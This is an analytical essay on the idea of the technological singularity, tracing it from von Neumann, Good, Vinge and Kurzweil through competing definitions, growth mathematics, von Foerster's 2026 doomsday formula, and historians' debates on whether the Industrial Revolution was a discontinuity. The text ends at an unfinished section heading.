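# The singularity as a jump in history: what it assumes about continuity, description and forecasting

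## What the singularity is said to be, and the picture of history behind it

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence, or human intelligence enhanced by technology, exceeds present human intelligence and the course of history breaks. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century, and the heads of AI companies now use the term in public. Authors agree much more on the term than on what breaks. Some say it is the familiar form of human affairs, others the human lead in intelligence, and others the ability to forecast. Much of this writing rests on a picture of history as two states of affairs with a gap between them.

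### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Writers described history as accelerating long before computers existed. At the start of the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a formula for the acceleration of progress based on how much coal a society burns. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on the idea's literary and political uses, reports that Adams also dated the climax to 2025.

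The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and modern computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. In Ulam's account, that progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The wording may be Ulam's own, since he was reporting the conversation rather than quoting it. The passage doesn't mention thinking machines, and it claims only that progress appears to be approaching a singularity. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for an especially badly behaved kind of point, and Ulam doesn't indicate how strictly either man meant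 it.

A page later Ulam describes how von Neumann made his own forecasts. His enormous knowledge of ancient history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the mathematical term for extending a function from a region where its values are known into one where they are not. Ulam thought most of his guesses about the approach and the campaigns of the Second World War amazingly good. But he also records a bad miss, von Neumann's belief almost as soon as the war was over that another calamity was extremely likely. Von Neumann, the first name in this tradition, therefore forecast by extrapolating from the past, and he did the same in print. His 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology?*, describes a crisis that arose because the industrial revolution had depended on ever more geographical and political space to spread into, and that space was running out. Von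 Neumann (1955), in *Of Historical Note*, an extract from the same essay, argues from "all experience" that even smaller technological changes than those in prospect transform political and social relationships.

The British statistician Irving John Good (1966) proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than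 not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

For Good, the break comes when humans lose their lead in intelligence, and with it their monopoly on invention. He was less settled on whether anyone could picture the result. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected that people would no longer have to work and named two possible outcomes, utopia and the extermination of the human race. By the time of the later paper, he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way", as quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, an online selection of his sentences.

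Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a novelist who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 (SF Encyclopedia, *Vinge, Vernor*), joined the word to the mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* as his first "fling" at the idea in print. His 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* developed it further. In Stephens's retelling, a handful of people wake from suspended animation some fifty million years ahead and find that everyone else has vanished. One character refuses to call this an extinction, arguing that almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years and that by 2200 people could raise intelligence itself, on which all progress rests. Soon they would have been able to reach any goal that somebody could state without contradiction. After that lay "a place where extrapolation breaks down and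 new models must be applied", and the survivors were not intelligent enough to understand those models.

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, names four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge writes that he would be surprised if such intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He argues by analogy that it would bring a break in history. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expects minds that ran such trials at much higher speed to open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals.

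Vinge thought that von Neumann had meant ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. He defines the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This definition combines a claim about people's models with a claim about the world. Models can become useless because the world has changed or because people can no longer see what lies ahead. Vinge's best-known image, an "opaque wall" that science-fiction writers felt across the future, is closer to the second case.

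Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. Stephens, a hostile critic who finds more prophecy than science in him, sets out Kurzweil's reasoning. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Kurzweil treats this as the latest stretch of a much longer curve that includes earlier kinds of computing hardware, then technology as a whole, then biological evolution. He expects people to merge with their machines at the end of the curve. The curve continues unbroken in this version, because Kurzweil's whole case depends on it. Human life within its present biological limits does end, as does the common expectation that the next decade will bring roughly as much change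 as the last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2007 that such accounts contradict one another, though readers had treated them as compatible. Kurzweil extends his trend lines through the point where Vinge says trend lines stop being useful. The smooth version has prominent supporters today. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity" and described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential" with no single decisive tipping point.

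### Two attempts at a definition

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished and named at least three meanings of "singularity". Verticality means that technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence means that minds far more capable than human ones come into existence. Unpredictability means that people beforehand cannot know what the world will be like afterwards, which is a much stronger claim than that they merely do not know.

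Extremely fast development, superintelligence and unpredictability need not occur together. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology, which could assemble almost anything from its molecules, but without superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but people would still have to design every complicated machine, which would take them years, so he did not expect a singularity. In a harder case, he supposed that development does become extremely fast and superintelligence does arrive, but that people turn out to have been able to foresee much of what followed. One could then say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called the choice a purely verbal question, worth settling so that people do not talk past each other, and he regretted that some writers had made unpredictability part of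 the definition.

Including unpredictability in the definition of the singularity changes what a critic has to show. A detailed and correct forecast of the world after superintelligence would then be evidence that no singularity took place, rather than simply information about the singularity.

Amnon Eden (2016) drew up a different list in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank that followed several years of conferences and an edited volume on the subject. Eden holds that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth at a rising rate in whatever quantity the author tracks, such as intelligence for Good or computations per dollar for Kurzweil. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, and Eden cites the remark in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann as its canonical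 statement. Superintelligence is intelligence so far above ours that IQ scores no longer measure anything.

This list has discontinuity where Bostrom's has unpredictability, but the two are harder to distinguish than their names suggest. Eden explains the discontinuity by comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from within which no light can reach an outside observer. He writes that we cannot foresee or understand what follows a singularity, just as we cannot peek past that boundary. The comparison describes a limit on what outside observers can see. According to general relativity, a traveller who falls through the horizon of a large black hole meets no gap in space there, although nobody outside can watch what happens next.

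Eden also allows the discontinuity to take a few hours, as in a "hard takeoff", or decades. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. It is hard if it is very fast and soft if it is gradual. People would live through the intermediate stages of a change that lasted decades, so "discontinuity" in Eden's sense need not mean that there is a gap between before and after.

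The physicist Eric Chaisson, whose work Eden summarises, follows a single physical quantity, the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes. He accepts that development accelerates and that something beyond sentient beings may come next, but he sees no reason to think that step more important, on a cosmic scale, than the earlier arrivals of complex systems. Eden considers this a powerful argument against the singularity, which he defines as requiring a break in history as well as acceleration and superintelligence.

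### The picture as four assumptions

A state of affairs is how things stand in the world at a time, under some description. At nine this morning, a bakery has forty loaves on the shelf and two customers at the counter. A heating engineer would describe the same room at the same moment by its temperature and draughts. Both descriptions are correct, but a big change in one, such as the loaves selling out, may not show up in the other. So anyone who says that history passes from one state to another has already chosen what to describe.

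With that in hand, the picture of the singularity as a break between two states comes to four assumptions:

1. There is a definite state of affairs before the singularity.
2. There is a definite state of affairs after it.
3. People can describe both states.
4. No continuous path leads from the earlier state to the later one.

A bank balance on payday satisfies all of them. It goes from £200 to £2,200 without ever standing at £1,000, and the account holder can read both figures. This is a jump, meaning a change in the level of a quantity with no values in between.

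Other everyday cases satisfy some of the assumptions and not others, which is why it helps to keep them separate. "Life before the telephone" doesn't pick out a single state, because a city may have had an exchange for decades before a village up the valley got a line. A river in flood has no new course until the water drops. A bath filling from ten centimetres to thirty passes through every depth between, so a continuous path joins two definite levels that anyone can describe. Opening the tap wider halfway through changes the rate suddenly, but the depth still rises without a gap, so the change is a kink and not a jump. A family's mortgage is definite, but the family's dog will never be able to describe it.

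The dog's case depends on what it takes to describe something. Here, a state is describable if people at a given time can characterise it truly and informatively in concepts they have or could learn. Nobody in 1850 had seen a telephone, but people would have learned something true and useful about one from the description "a wire that carries your voice to the next town". They would have learned almost nothing from "things will be very different", though that might be just as true.

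Being unable to describe something is also different from being unable to predict it. Nobody can predict which numbers next week's lottery will draw, but anyone can describe every possible result. A prediction horizon is the time beyond which a given observer can no longer forecast usefully. It depends on the observer as well as on events. For example, a farmer may be able to forecast the weather a few hours ahead, while a meteorologist with satellite pictures may be able to forecast the same weather several days ahead.

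The four assumptions conflict if the world after the singularity is also said to be beyond human understanding. If nobody can describe the later state, the third assumption is false, and the claim of a jump loses much of its content. An account holder who knows that the balance was £200, but can say nothing about what came next, cannot report that it jumped. It may have risen penny by penny, or the bank may have closed the account. There might still be a definite later state with a real gap before it, since the world can change without anyone being able to describe the change. But the person who announces the gap can describe only the state before it, and has so far reported only a limit on their own ability to describe what follows.

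Vinge expected that after the singularity, minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and selves would be able to merge, copy parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He also wrote that the new era fits a "larger tradition of change and cooperation", perhaps older than biological life. If those statements are true and informative, people can describe the later state at least in part, and the wall is not fully opaque. If they are not, the phrase "from one state to another" identifies only the present state and leaves the later one unspecified.

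## Jumps, kinks and infinite points in mathematics

The last of the four assumptions is that no continuous path leads from the earlier state to the later one. Mathematicians define "continuous" exactly. Let f(t) be a quantity that changes over time, such as the depth of water in a bath. It is continuous at a time t₀ if, however close to f(t₀) it is required to stay, it stays that close throughout some short enough interval around t₀. In symbols, for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a margin δ > 0 such that |f(t) − f(t₀)| < ε whenever |t − t₀| < δ. For example, with the tap running, the depth may stay within a millimetre of its noon value from one second before noon to one second after. If the tolerance is reduced to a thousandth of a millimetre, a margin of a thousandth of a second either side of noon is small enough.

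Under this definition, a continuous quantity can change at any speed, even rising a millionfold in a minute. A discontinuous change can also be small, as when a bank balance goes up by a single penny. Evidence that a change was very fast is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a jump.

### Jump, kink, pole and essential singularity

An otherwise smooth curve can fail to be smooth at a single point in several ways. At a jump, like the one in the payday balance, the curve approaches one finite value from before the point and a different finite value from after it. At a kink, like the one caused by opening the tap wider, the two values agree but the slope changes abruptly.

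A pole is a point where the curve runs to infinity. The simplest example is 1/(t₀ − t). One year before t₀ it equals 1, a hundredth of a year before it equals 100, and it passes every number, however large, before t₀ arrives. At t₀ itself the formula would mean dividing by zero, so it has no value. (Strictly, mathematicians keep the word for curves that grow like a whole-number power of 1/(t₀ − t), but curves with fractional powers run to infinity in the same way.)

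Near an essential singularity, a curve approaches no limit, finite or infinite. For example, sin(1/(t₀ − t)) oscillates faster and faster as t approaches t₀, reaching 1 and −1 infinitely often in the last second before t₀. The full definition concerns functions of complex numbers. In any region around an essential singularity, however small, such a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

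Only a jump or a kink has a definite level on each side. An economy that grows at 2 per cent a year up to some date and at 10 per cent afterwards has a kink at that date. Anyone who says that history will pass from one describable state to another therefore has a jump or a kink in mind, although the word "singularity" suggests a pole. A curve approaching a pole has a definite value at every moment, but those values grow without limit, so there is no later level for it to reach. If Ulam meant "essential singularity" strictly, human affairs would not be heading for a new condition, because a curve near such a point does not settle towards any value.

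Whether a real record shows a jump also depends on the scale. World population counted person by person changes by one at every birth and death, so it moves only in jumps. Demographers draw it as a smooth curve because one person in eight billion makes no difference to them. Two censuses taken ten years apart can't show whether the population rose suddenly or steadily between them. Exact continuity is a property of models, and one can say only that a change in the data was sudden compared with the interval between measurements.

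### Growth that feeds on itself

One equation covers most of the growth curves that come up in discussions of the singularity, including fits of long-run economic output and models of AI that improves AI:

dA/dt = kA^p

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, A is the amount of something, dA/dt is its growth rate, and k is a positive constant. The exponent p measures how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. When p = 0, A grows by the same amount every year. Doubling A doubles its growth rate when p = 1, as with compound interest, and quadruples it when p = 2.

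To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^p and integrate. If the amount at the start is A₀, then for any p other than 1

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

When p is below 1, the right-hand side keeps rising, and A grows like a power of time, which in the long run is slower than any exponential. When p equals 1, the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt), which doubles at fixed intervals for ever. When p is above 1, the left-hand side is one over a power of A, and the right-hand side falls in a straight line. It reaches zero, which would make A infinite, at

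t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

All three kinds of growth in the table start at A₀ = 1 with k = 0.1, so each initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| Years elapsed | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no value |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | no value |

In the last column the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. The intervals keep halving and add up to ten years, so infinitely many doublings happen before t* = 10. This is a finite-time blow-up, and the amount grows continuously at every moment before t*, passing through 98 and 99 on its way to 100. Someone living through this growth would find no break in it before t*, and there is no last moment before t*. At t = 20 the formula gives −1, which is meaningless for an amount.

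### Doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known blow-up with a date attached concerns the number of people on Earth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the usual assumption about animal populations, that crowding slows growth until numbers level off, as with fruit flies in milk bottles. They suggested that it might not hold for creatures that communicate. People can form coalitions against the hazards of nature, so a larger population might grow faster per head. The three authors, all from the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, tested this on 24 estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit gave an exponent p of about 2.01 and the formula

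N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The estimates typically missed this curve by about 7 per cent. Its infinite point falls in mid-November 2026, but with a margin of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a Friday the thirteenth was a flourish.

The actual population figures below for the earlier dates come from Population Review's *World Population*, which shows the total doubling to 6 billion between 1960 and 1999. The latest figure is a United Nations projection for July, taken from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 8.2 billion.

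| | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 2.79 billion | about 3 billion | 1.5% |
| Start of 2000 | 6.88 billion | a little over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | about 8.3 billion | 114% |

The date has now passed, and nothing happened to the population on it. People were still multiplying at roughly 0.8 per cent a year.

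The date at which population growth left the curve depends on whether one looks at the growth rate or the total. The growth rate peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent a year and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). The formula gives a rate of about 1.5 per cent for 1963, rising after that. Population was therefore growing faster than the formula required when the rate began to fall, and the total stayed ahead of the formula for decades. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the total still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday, whereas IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993. The disagreement is slight. World population reached 5 billion in 1987, when the formula gives 4.7 billion, and 6 billion in 1999, when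 it gives 6.8 billion, so the total fell below the formula between those years, about thirty years after the growth rate peaked. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, says of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that he "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

Some later accounts, such as UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), describe the model as exponential, but an exponential would have produced no doomsday. The infinite point arises only because the model's exponent is about 2 instead of 1. A population of 3 billion in 1960 that kept growing at the formula's rate for that year, 1.5 per cent, would have reached about 8 billion by November 2026. That is close to the actual figure, partly by luck, since the actual rate was first well above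 1.5 per cent and then well below it.

Newspapers and magazines read the infinite point in von Foerster's population paper as an event from the start. Two weeks after the paper came out, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). The paper's subtitle said only that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". But von Foerster and his colleagues also invited the reading as an event, writing that on doomsday the clever population "annihilates itself" and that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be squeezed to death.

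The formula describes no such event. From about May 2025, it has the population doubling in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Eleven hours before t*, there would be one person on every square metre of land. The infinite point therefore shows only that growth had to leave the curve before t*, not when or why it would slow. Growth began to slow more than sixty years before that date because birth rates fell. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to cut the birth rate to about half, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK.

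The date's apparent precision was also worth little. The 1960 paper calculates that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the margin was about ten years. The shrinking margin measures only how well two thousand years of population estimates agreed with one formula, not whether the formula would continue to hold. Extended backwards, the same formula puts the first human being, the point where N = 1, about 200 billion years ago, which the paper notes was far older than any estimate of the age of the universe.

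### Models that move in steps

Even the infinity depends on the choice to treat time as continuous. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) studies models in which new things arise from combinations of old ones. If births depend on the number of possible pairs among N people, growth is proportional to N(N − 1)/2, and so roughly to N² when N is large, which gives von Foerster's curve. But the underlying model advances in steps, with each period's total determining how much is added to reach the next. The finite-time infinity appears only when the modellers shrink the step to zero, so that every addition starts contributing to growth immediately.

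Ordinary arithmetic on the p = 2 example shows why. If growth is added once a year instead of continuously, next year's A equals this year's A plus 0.1 × A². Starting from 1, the amount is 1.1 after one year and about 6.1 after ten, when the continuous version becomes infinite. After fifteen years it is about 16,000, and after twenty it is a number with 104 digits. These figures are absurd for a population, but each is finite because each step adds a finite number to a finite number. The calculation can therefore continue past year ten indefinitely. Shorter steps make the totals follow the continuous curve more closely, but no step of fixed length, however short, produces an infinite total.

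Real growth also has something like a minimum step, because pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes many years to become a parent. This removes the infinite point but doesn't make the model trustworthy, since a forecast of 10¹⁰³ people is no better than a forecast of infinitely many. Bellina and colleagues accept that their equations contain no outside limits, such as finite resources, and so cannot predict a change of course. For the same reason, they reject the idea that a blow-up date is a sign of an imminent slowdown, and they conclude that the value of t* is practically unrelated to any constraint on growth.

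Their work on American patents shows that recombination need not lead to a blow-up. The number of patents grows exponentially with the number of technology codes that patent examiners use. The number of codes grew linearly until about 1980, so the number of patents grew exponentially over time, and exponential growth does not reach infinity in a finite time.

### Charts on which the end is always near

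The chart "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's book plots major events in the history of life and technology by how long ago they happened and how soon the next one followed. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the value by ten. The points fall close to a straight line running down towards the present.

Kurzweil's points stopped some thirty years short of the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to his own day and remarked, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), that the singularity ought then to be imminent, not forty years off. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this into a general objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that the steep part of the chart is an artefact of when it is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin, the inventors of radio or the builders of the first cities had drawn the same chart,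 it would have shown the singularity arriving in their own time.

Suppose that a list's notable events lie a million years back, then 100,000, then 10,000, and so on down to 10 years and 1 year. The rate of events is then inversely proportional to the time before the present. It has a pole, or infinite point, at today's date because the person making the chart measured everything back from today. Bellina and colleagues fit curves of this form to two published lists of milestones, one running from the first stars to the internet and the other from the origin of life to modern times. The infinite points come out at 2029 and 2027. Scholars compiled both lists in the early 2000s, which is effectively the same date on a scale of billions of years.

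Kelly also applies the objection to exponential growth on ordinary axes, and here he is right for a different reason. If something doubles every year, the last year accounts for half the height of the chart, wherever the chart ends. The curve appears to shoot upwards in year ten if the chart ends there, but year ten lies in the flat part if the chart continues to year twenty. However, Kelly confuses two kinds of chart when he writes that a log-log chart turns an exponential into a straight line. That happens when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. A straight line on a log-log chart means that the quantity varies as a power of the time to the zero date, as with von Foerster's curve.

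This difference limits the objection. Von Foerster and colleagues also used a log-log chart, but they did not set its zero at the present. They estimated the date from the data and noted that the points would lie on a straight line only if that date was right. If their curve is plotted against years before 1960 instead, the line flattens, because the population was nearly the same ten years, one year and one month before 1960. Population figures can therefore rule out an infinite point at the present. Kurzweil's milestones hardly can, because moving the zero date by forty years changes the distance to an event a million years ago by only 0.004 per cent, and only the last few events would reveal the mistake. Von Foerster's date was a testable estimate that later proved wrong, whereas the date on the countdown chart comes largely from the choice of zero.

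Kurzweil agreed that nobody should extend a log-log line in this way and said he had meant the chart only to show that change had accelerated. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) added that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, not a point of infinity. In the full reply, which Veneer Magazine reprinted alongside Kelly's essay, he called discussions of infinity irrelevant. He also agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he argued that smooth growth could still be explosive once it reached a level that mattered. When ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000 and then 40,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the curve had the same shape, but the network was growing from 10 million machines to 20 million and then 40 million,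 which changed the world.

This is a fair answer to part of Kelly's case. An exponential has no special point of its own, but it can reach a threshold set by something else, such as the number of people who might want a connection or the computing power needed to simulate a brain, which Kurzweil put at 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The date when it does so doesn't depend on how the chart is drawn. But the curve passes the threshold without a jump or even a kink. Any break at that point must be in something other than the quantity on the chart, and Kurzweil would have to identify it and show that it breaks.

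### What Vinge kept of the word

In his 1998 replies to Bostrom and other commentators, Vinge wrote that his version of the singularity did not imply that anything becomes infinite. He thought the name's greatest weakness was probably that it suggested infinity. He rather liked "the transcendence" as an alternative, though he saw that it had religious overtones.

He wanted the metaphor to convey a wall or prediction horizon. He traced it to general relativity and, behind that, to mathematical modelling, where a singularity can mark a point at which a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description. This meaning is sensible, and physicists and engineers use it, but it is much weaker, because a model can fail at a point that the thing it describes passes without any break.

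Von Foerster's formula for world population was smooth and simple. It failed some time between the 1960s and the 1990s, while the population went on rising without a gap. More complicated models replaced it. The Census Bureau, for example, builds its estimates from data on births, deaths and migration in individual countries, and the United Nations (2024) expects the total to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. This was a singularity in Vinge's fallback sense, and the people who lived through it worked out the better model themselves. Vinge's claim about superhuman intelligence requires the further premise that people would be unable to do so again, which no growth curve can establish.

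## Whether history has moved by jumps

The idea of the singularity as a gap between two states gets much of its plausibility from earlier cases, above all the Industrial Revolution. If that was a jump, another is easy to imagine. Historians have argued for decades about whether it was one, and part of their disagreement is about what "continuity" means.

### What historians mean by continuity

In his essay "On the Concept of Continuity in History" (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron distinguished five things that historians can mean by "continuity".

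- Constancy of direction: the share of people who work on farms falls in every census for a century. A reversal of the trend would be a discontinuity.
- Periodicity: booms and slumps follow one another every decade or so. The discontinuity comes when the cycle stops.
- Endogenous change: a town grows because its own merchants prosper. A plague that arrives by ship and kills half the town is a discontinuity, because the cause came from outside.
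- Length of the causal regress: historians can trace the causes of a change a long way back. Tocqueville traced the centralised government of revolutionary France to the old monarchy, which made the Revolution look less like a break.
- Stability of the rate of change: income grows at 1 per cent a year for decades. If growth moves to 3 per cent, that is a discontinuity, even though income itself never leaps.

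An intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would break the stability of the rate of change, but it need not break the other kinds of continuity. Machine intelligence would be an endogenous cause, since people are building it on purpose, and its own causes go back at least to von Neumann's generation. Vinge's prediction horizon wouldn't shorten the causal regress either, because it limits what people can forecast, not what they can trace afterwards. Altman's "one crazy exponential" wouldn't break even the stability of the rate, since an exponential grows by the same percentage every year.

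None of Gerschenkron's senses requires a jump as mathematicians define it. Historians who report a discontinuity in growth usually mean a kink, and so did Gerschenkron, who looked for marked surges in the rate of industrial growth in nineteenth-century Europe. He also thought of continuity as a tool that historians bring to their material rather than something they find in it.

The historian Penelope Corfield distinguishes persistence from gradual change. In her *Dimensions of The Long Term*, continuity means tradition or inertia, as when people still learn mainly from one another face to face. Gradual change is a separate force whose effects are hard to detect in the short term. Over a long period, it can leave little of what was there at the start. A language, for example, can change so gradually that every generation understands its grandparents, yet end up with hardly a word that its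 first speakers would recognise.

### Strong and moderate discontinuism

Social scientists also disagree about how sharply the modern world broke with what came before. Hewson (2019), in *Discontinuism and Its Discontents*, describes a strong and a moderate view. Strong discontinuists hold most or all of six claims about some feature of the present world: that it is recent, has shallow roots, appeared suddenly, came about through a very large transformation, belongs to an epoch sharply distinct from earlier ones, and probably won't last.

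Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation*, a classic history of market society, meets the full description. In Polanyi's account, markets played a minor part in economic life until the nineteenth century, when British legislation created a market society and people began to work for gain rather than subsistence. He expected this market society to be short-lived, because he thought a self-regulating market would destroy the society around it. Hewson objects that markets mattered long before then, that no government could have created a market society out of nothing, and that market society has lasted, with many modifications.

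Moderate discontinuists accept that very large changes made the modern world, but they expect that world to mix old and new parts, some of which arrived slowly. One example is the debate over why Western Europe grew so much richer than Asia. Kenneth Pomeranz argued that England and the Yangzi delta in China were about equally developed until 1800, and that coal and colonies then put England ahead. On Hewson's account, a moderate discontinuist would answer that several divergences came earlier, including the scientific revolution and the constitutional state.

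The idea of the singularity applies strong discontinuism to the future, predicting that a sudden transformation will soon end the present era. Hewson's criticism of historical accounts does not refute this idea, since nobody can yet check how far back the origins of a future break go. But it does give a reason for caution, because writers who announced a complete break have tended to underrate what already existed. The moderate position holds that some things are old and others new, and that some changes are fast and others slow. Its weakness is that it is hard to prove wrong until somebody measures a particular change.

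### British growth in annual rates

Economic historians have measured the Industrial Revolution more thoroughly than any comparable change. The best-known account of it as a sudden break is *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), by the American economist Walt Rostow. Rostow argued that an economy "takes off" within two or three decades, when investment rises from about 5 per cent of national income to more than 10 per cent and growth becomes normal. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802.

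Early national-income estimates by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole seemed to show a leap, though only after 1800. In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the estimates of income growth sharply downwards. They argued that only a few fairly small sectors, such as cotton, wool, iron and machinery, made rapid progress before 1830. The table gives average annual growth in per cent, from Mokyr's survey in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*.

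| Period | Income per head (Deane and Cole) | Income per head (Crafts) | Industrial output (Deane and Cole) | Industrial output (Crafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 1760–1800 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.61 | 0.52 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1830–1870 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.9 | – |

Deane and Cole's growth rates imply that income per head almost doubled between 1760 and 1830. Crafts's rates imply that it rose by a quarter, and that it grew more slowly from 1760 to 1800 than it had before. The largest change in his income figures comes after 1830, by which point most histories of the Industrial Revolution have ended.

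On Crafts's figures, income per head rose by only about 7 per cent in total between 1760 and 1800. That makes a jump in any single year unlikely, though averages over several decades can't rule one out. The only large rises in the table took place over thirty or forty years.

Critics have challenged the revision. Javier Cuenca argued that cotton prices fell rapidly after 1770, so output must have grown faster than Crafts and Harley thought. His correction would raise the economy's growth between 1760 and 1801 from about 1 per cent a year to about 1.4 per cent. Total output would then have risen by 75 per cent over the period instead of 49. Since population rose by about 40 per cent, income per head would have risen by a quarter instead of 6 per cent. Peter Temin objected that Britain kept its advantage in exporting linen, glass, pottery, soap, candles and many other goods, which would be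 odd if only a few industries had improved. Despite these disputes, Mokyr reports a consensus that long-term growth of the whole economy shows no sharp break.

Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell and colleagues later reconstructed the national accounts back to the Middle Ages in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*. They estimated that income per head grew at about 0.2 per cent a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and at about 0.5 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1870, slower than the 0.7 per cent that Crafts's column implies for the later period. They also found that medieval and early modern growth came in bursts, the strongest around the Black Death and in the later seventeenth century.

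### Fast industries in a slow economy

Some industries changed much faster than the totals. Between 1700 and 1760, cotton output grew at 1.4 per cent a year, and over the next forty years it grew at 7.6 per cent. Iron's growth rate rose from 0.6 per cent to 4.1 per cent. In linen, a traditional industry, it rose only from 1.25 per cent to 1.44 per cent.

Mokyr explains with a simple calculation why such bursts hardly showed in national income at first. Suppose that a modern sector makes up 10 per cent of the economy and grows at 4 per cent a year, while the traditional 90 per cent grows at 1 per cent. The whole economy then grows at

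0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 per cent.

The modern sector grows faster, so its share of output rises, but only slowly. After ten years the economy is growing at 1.39 per cent, and after thirty years at about 1.6 per cent. The two sectors are equal in size only after about 75 years, when overall growth is 2.5 per cent. After a century, the traditional sector still accounts for about a third of output.

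Mokyr's conclusion that an abrupt change in the whole economy is a mathematical impossibility is slightly too strong. If the modern sector's growth had risen from 1 per cent to 4 per cent overnight, overall growth would have risen from 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent overnight, a small but abrupt change. The arithmetic proves that a small sector can't immediately cause a large change in overall growth, because the size of the change depends on the sector's share of the economy when it speeds up.

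Two historians can look at the same decades and disagree about continuity without either making a mistake. Patent counts turn sharply upwards in the late 1750s, while national income doesn't. Mokyr, following the economist Deirdre McCloskey, denies that any test can decide which of the two "measures" the Industrial Revolution.

### A difference in kind

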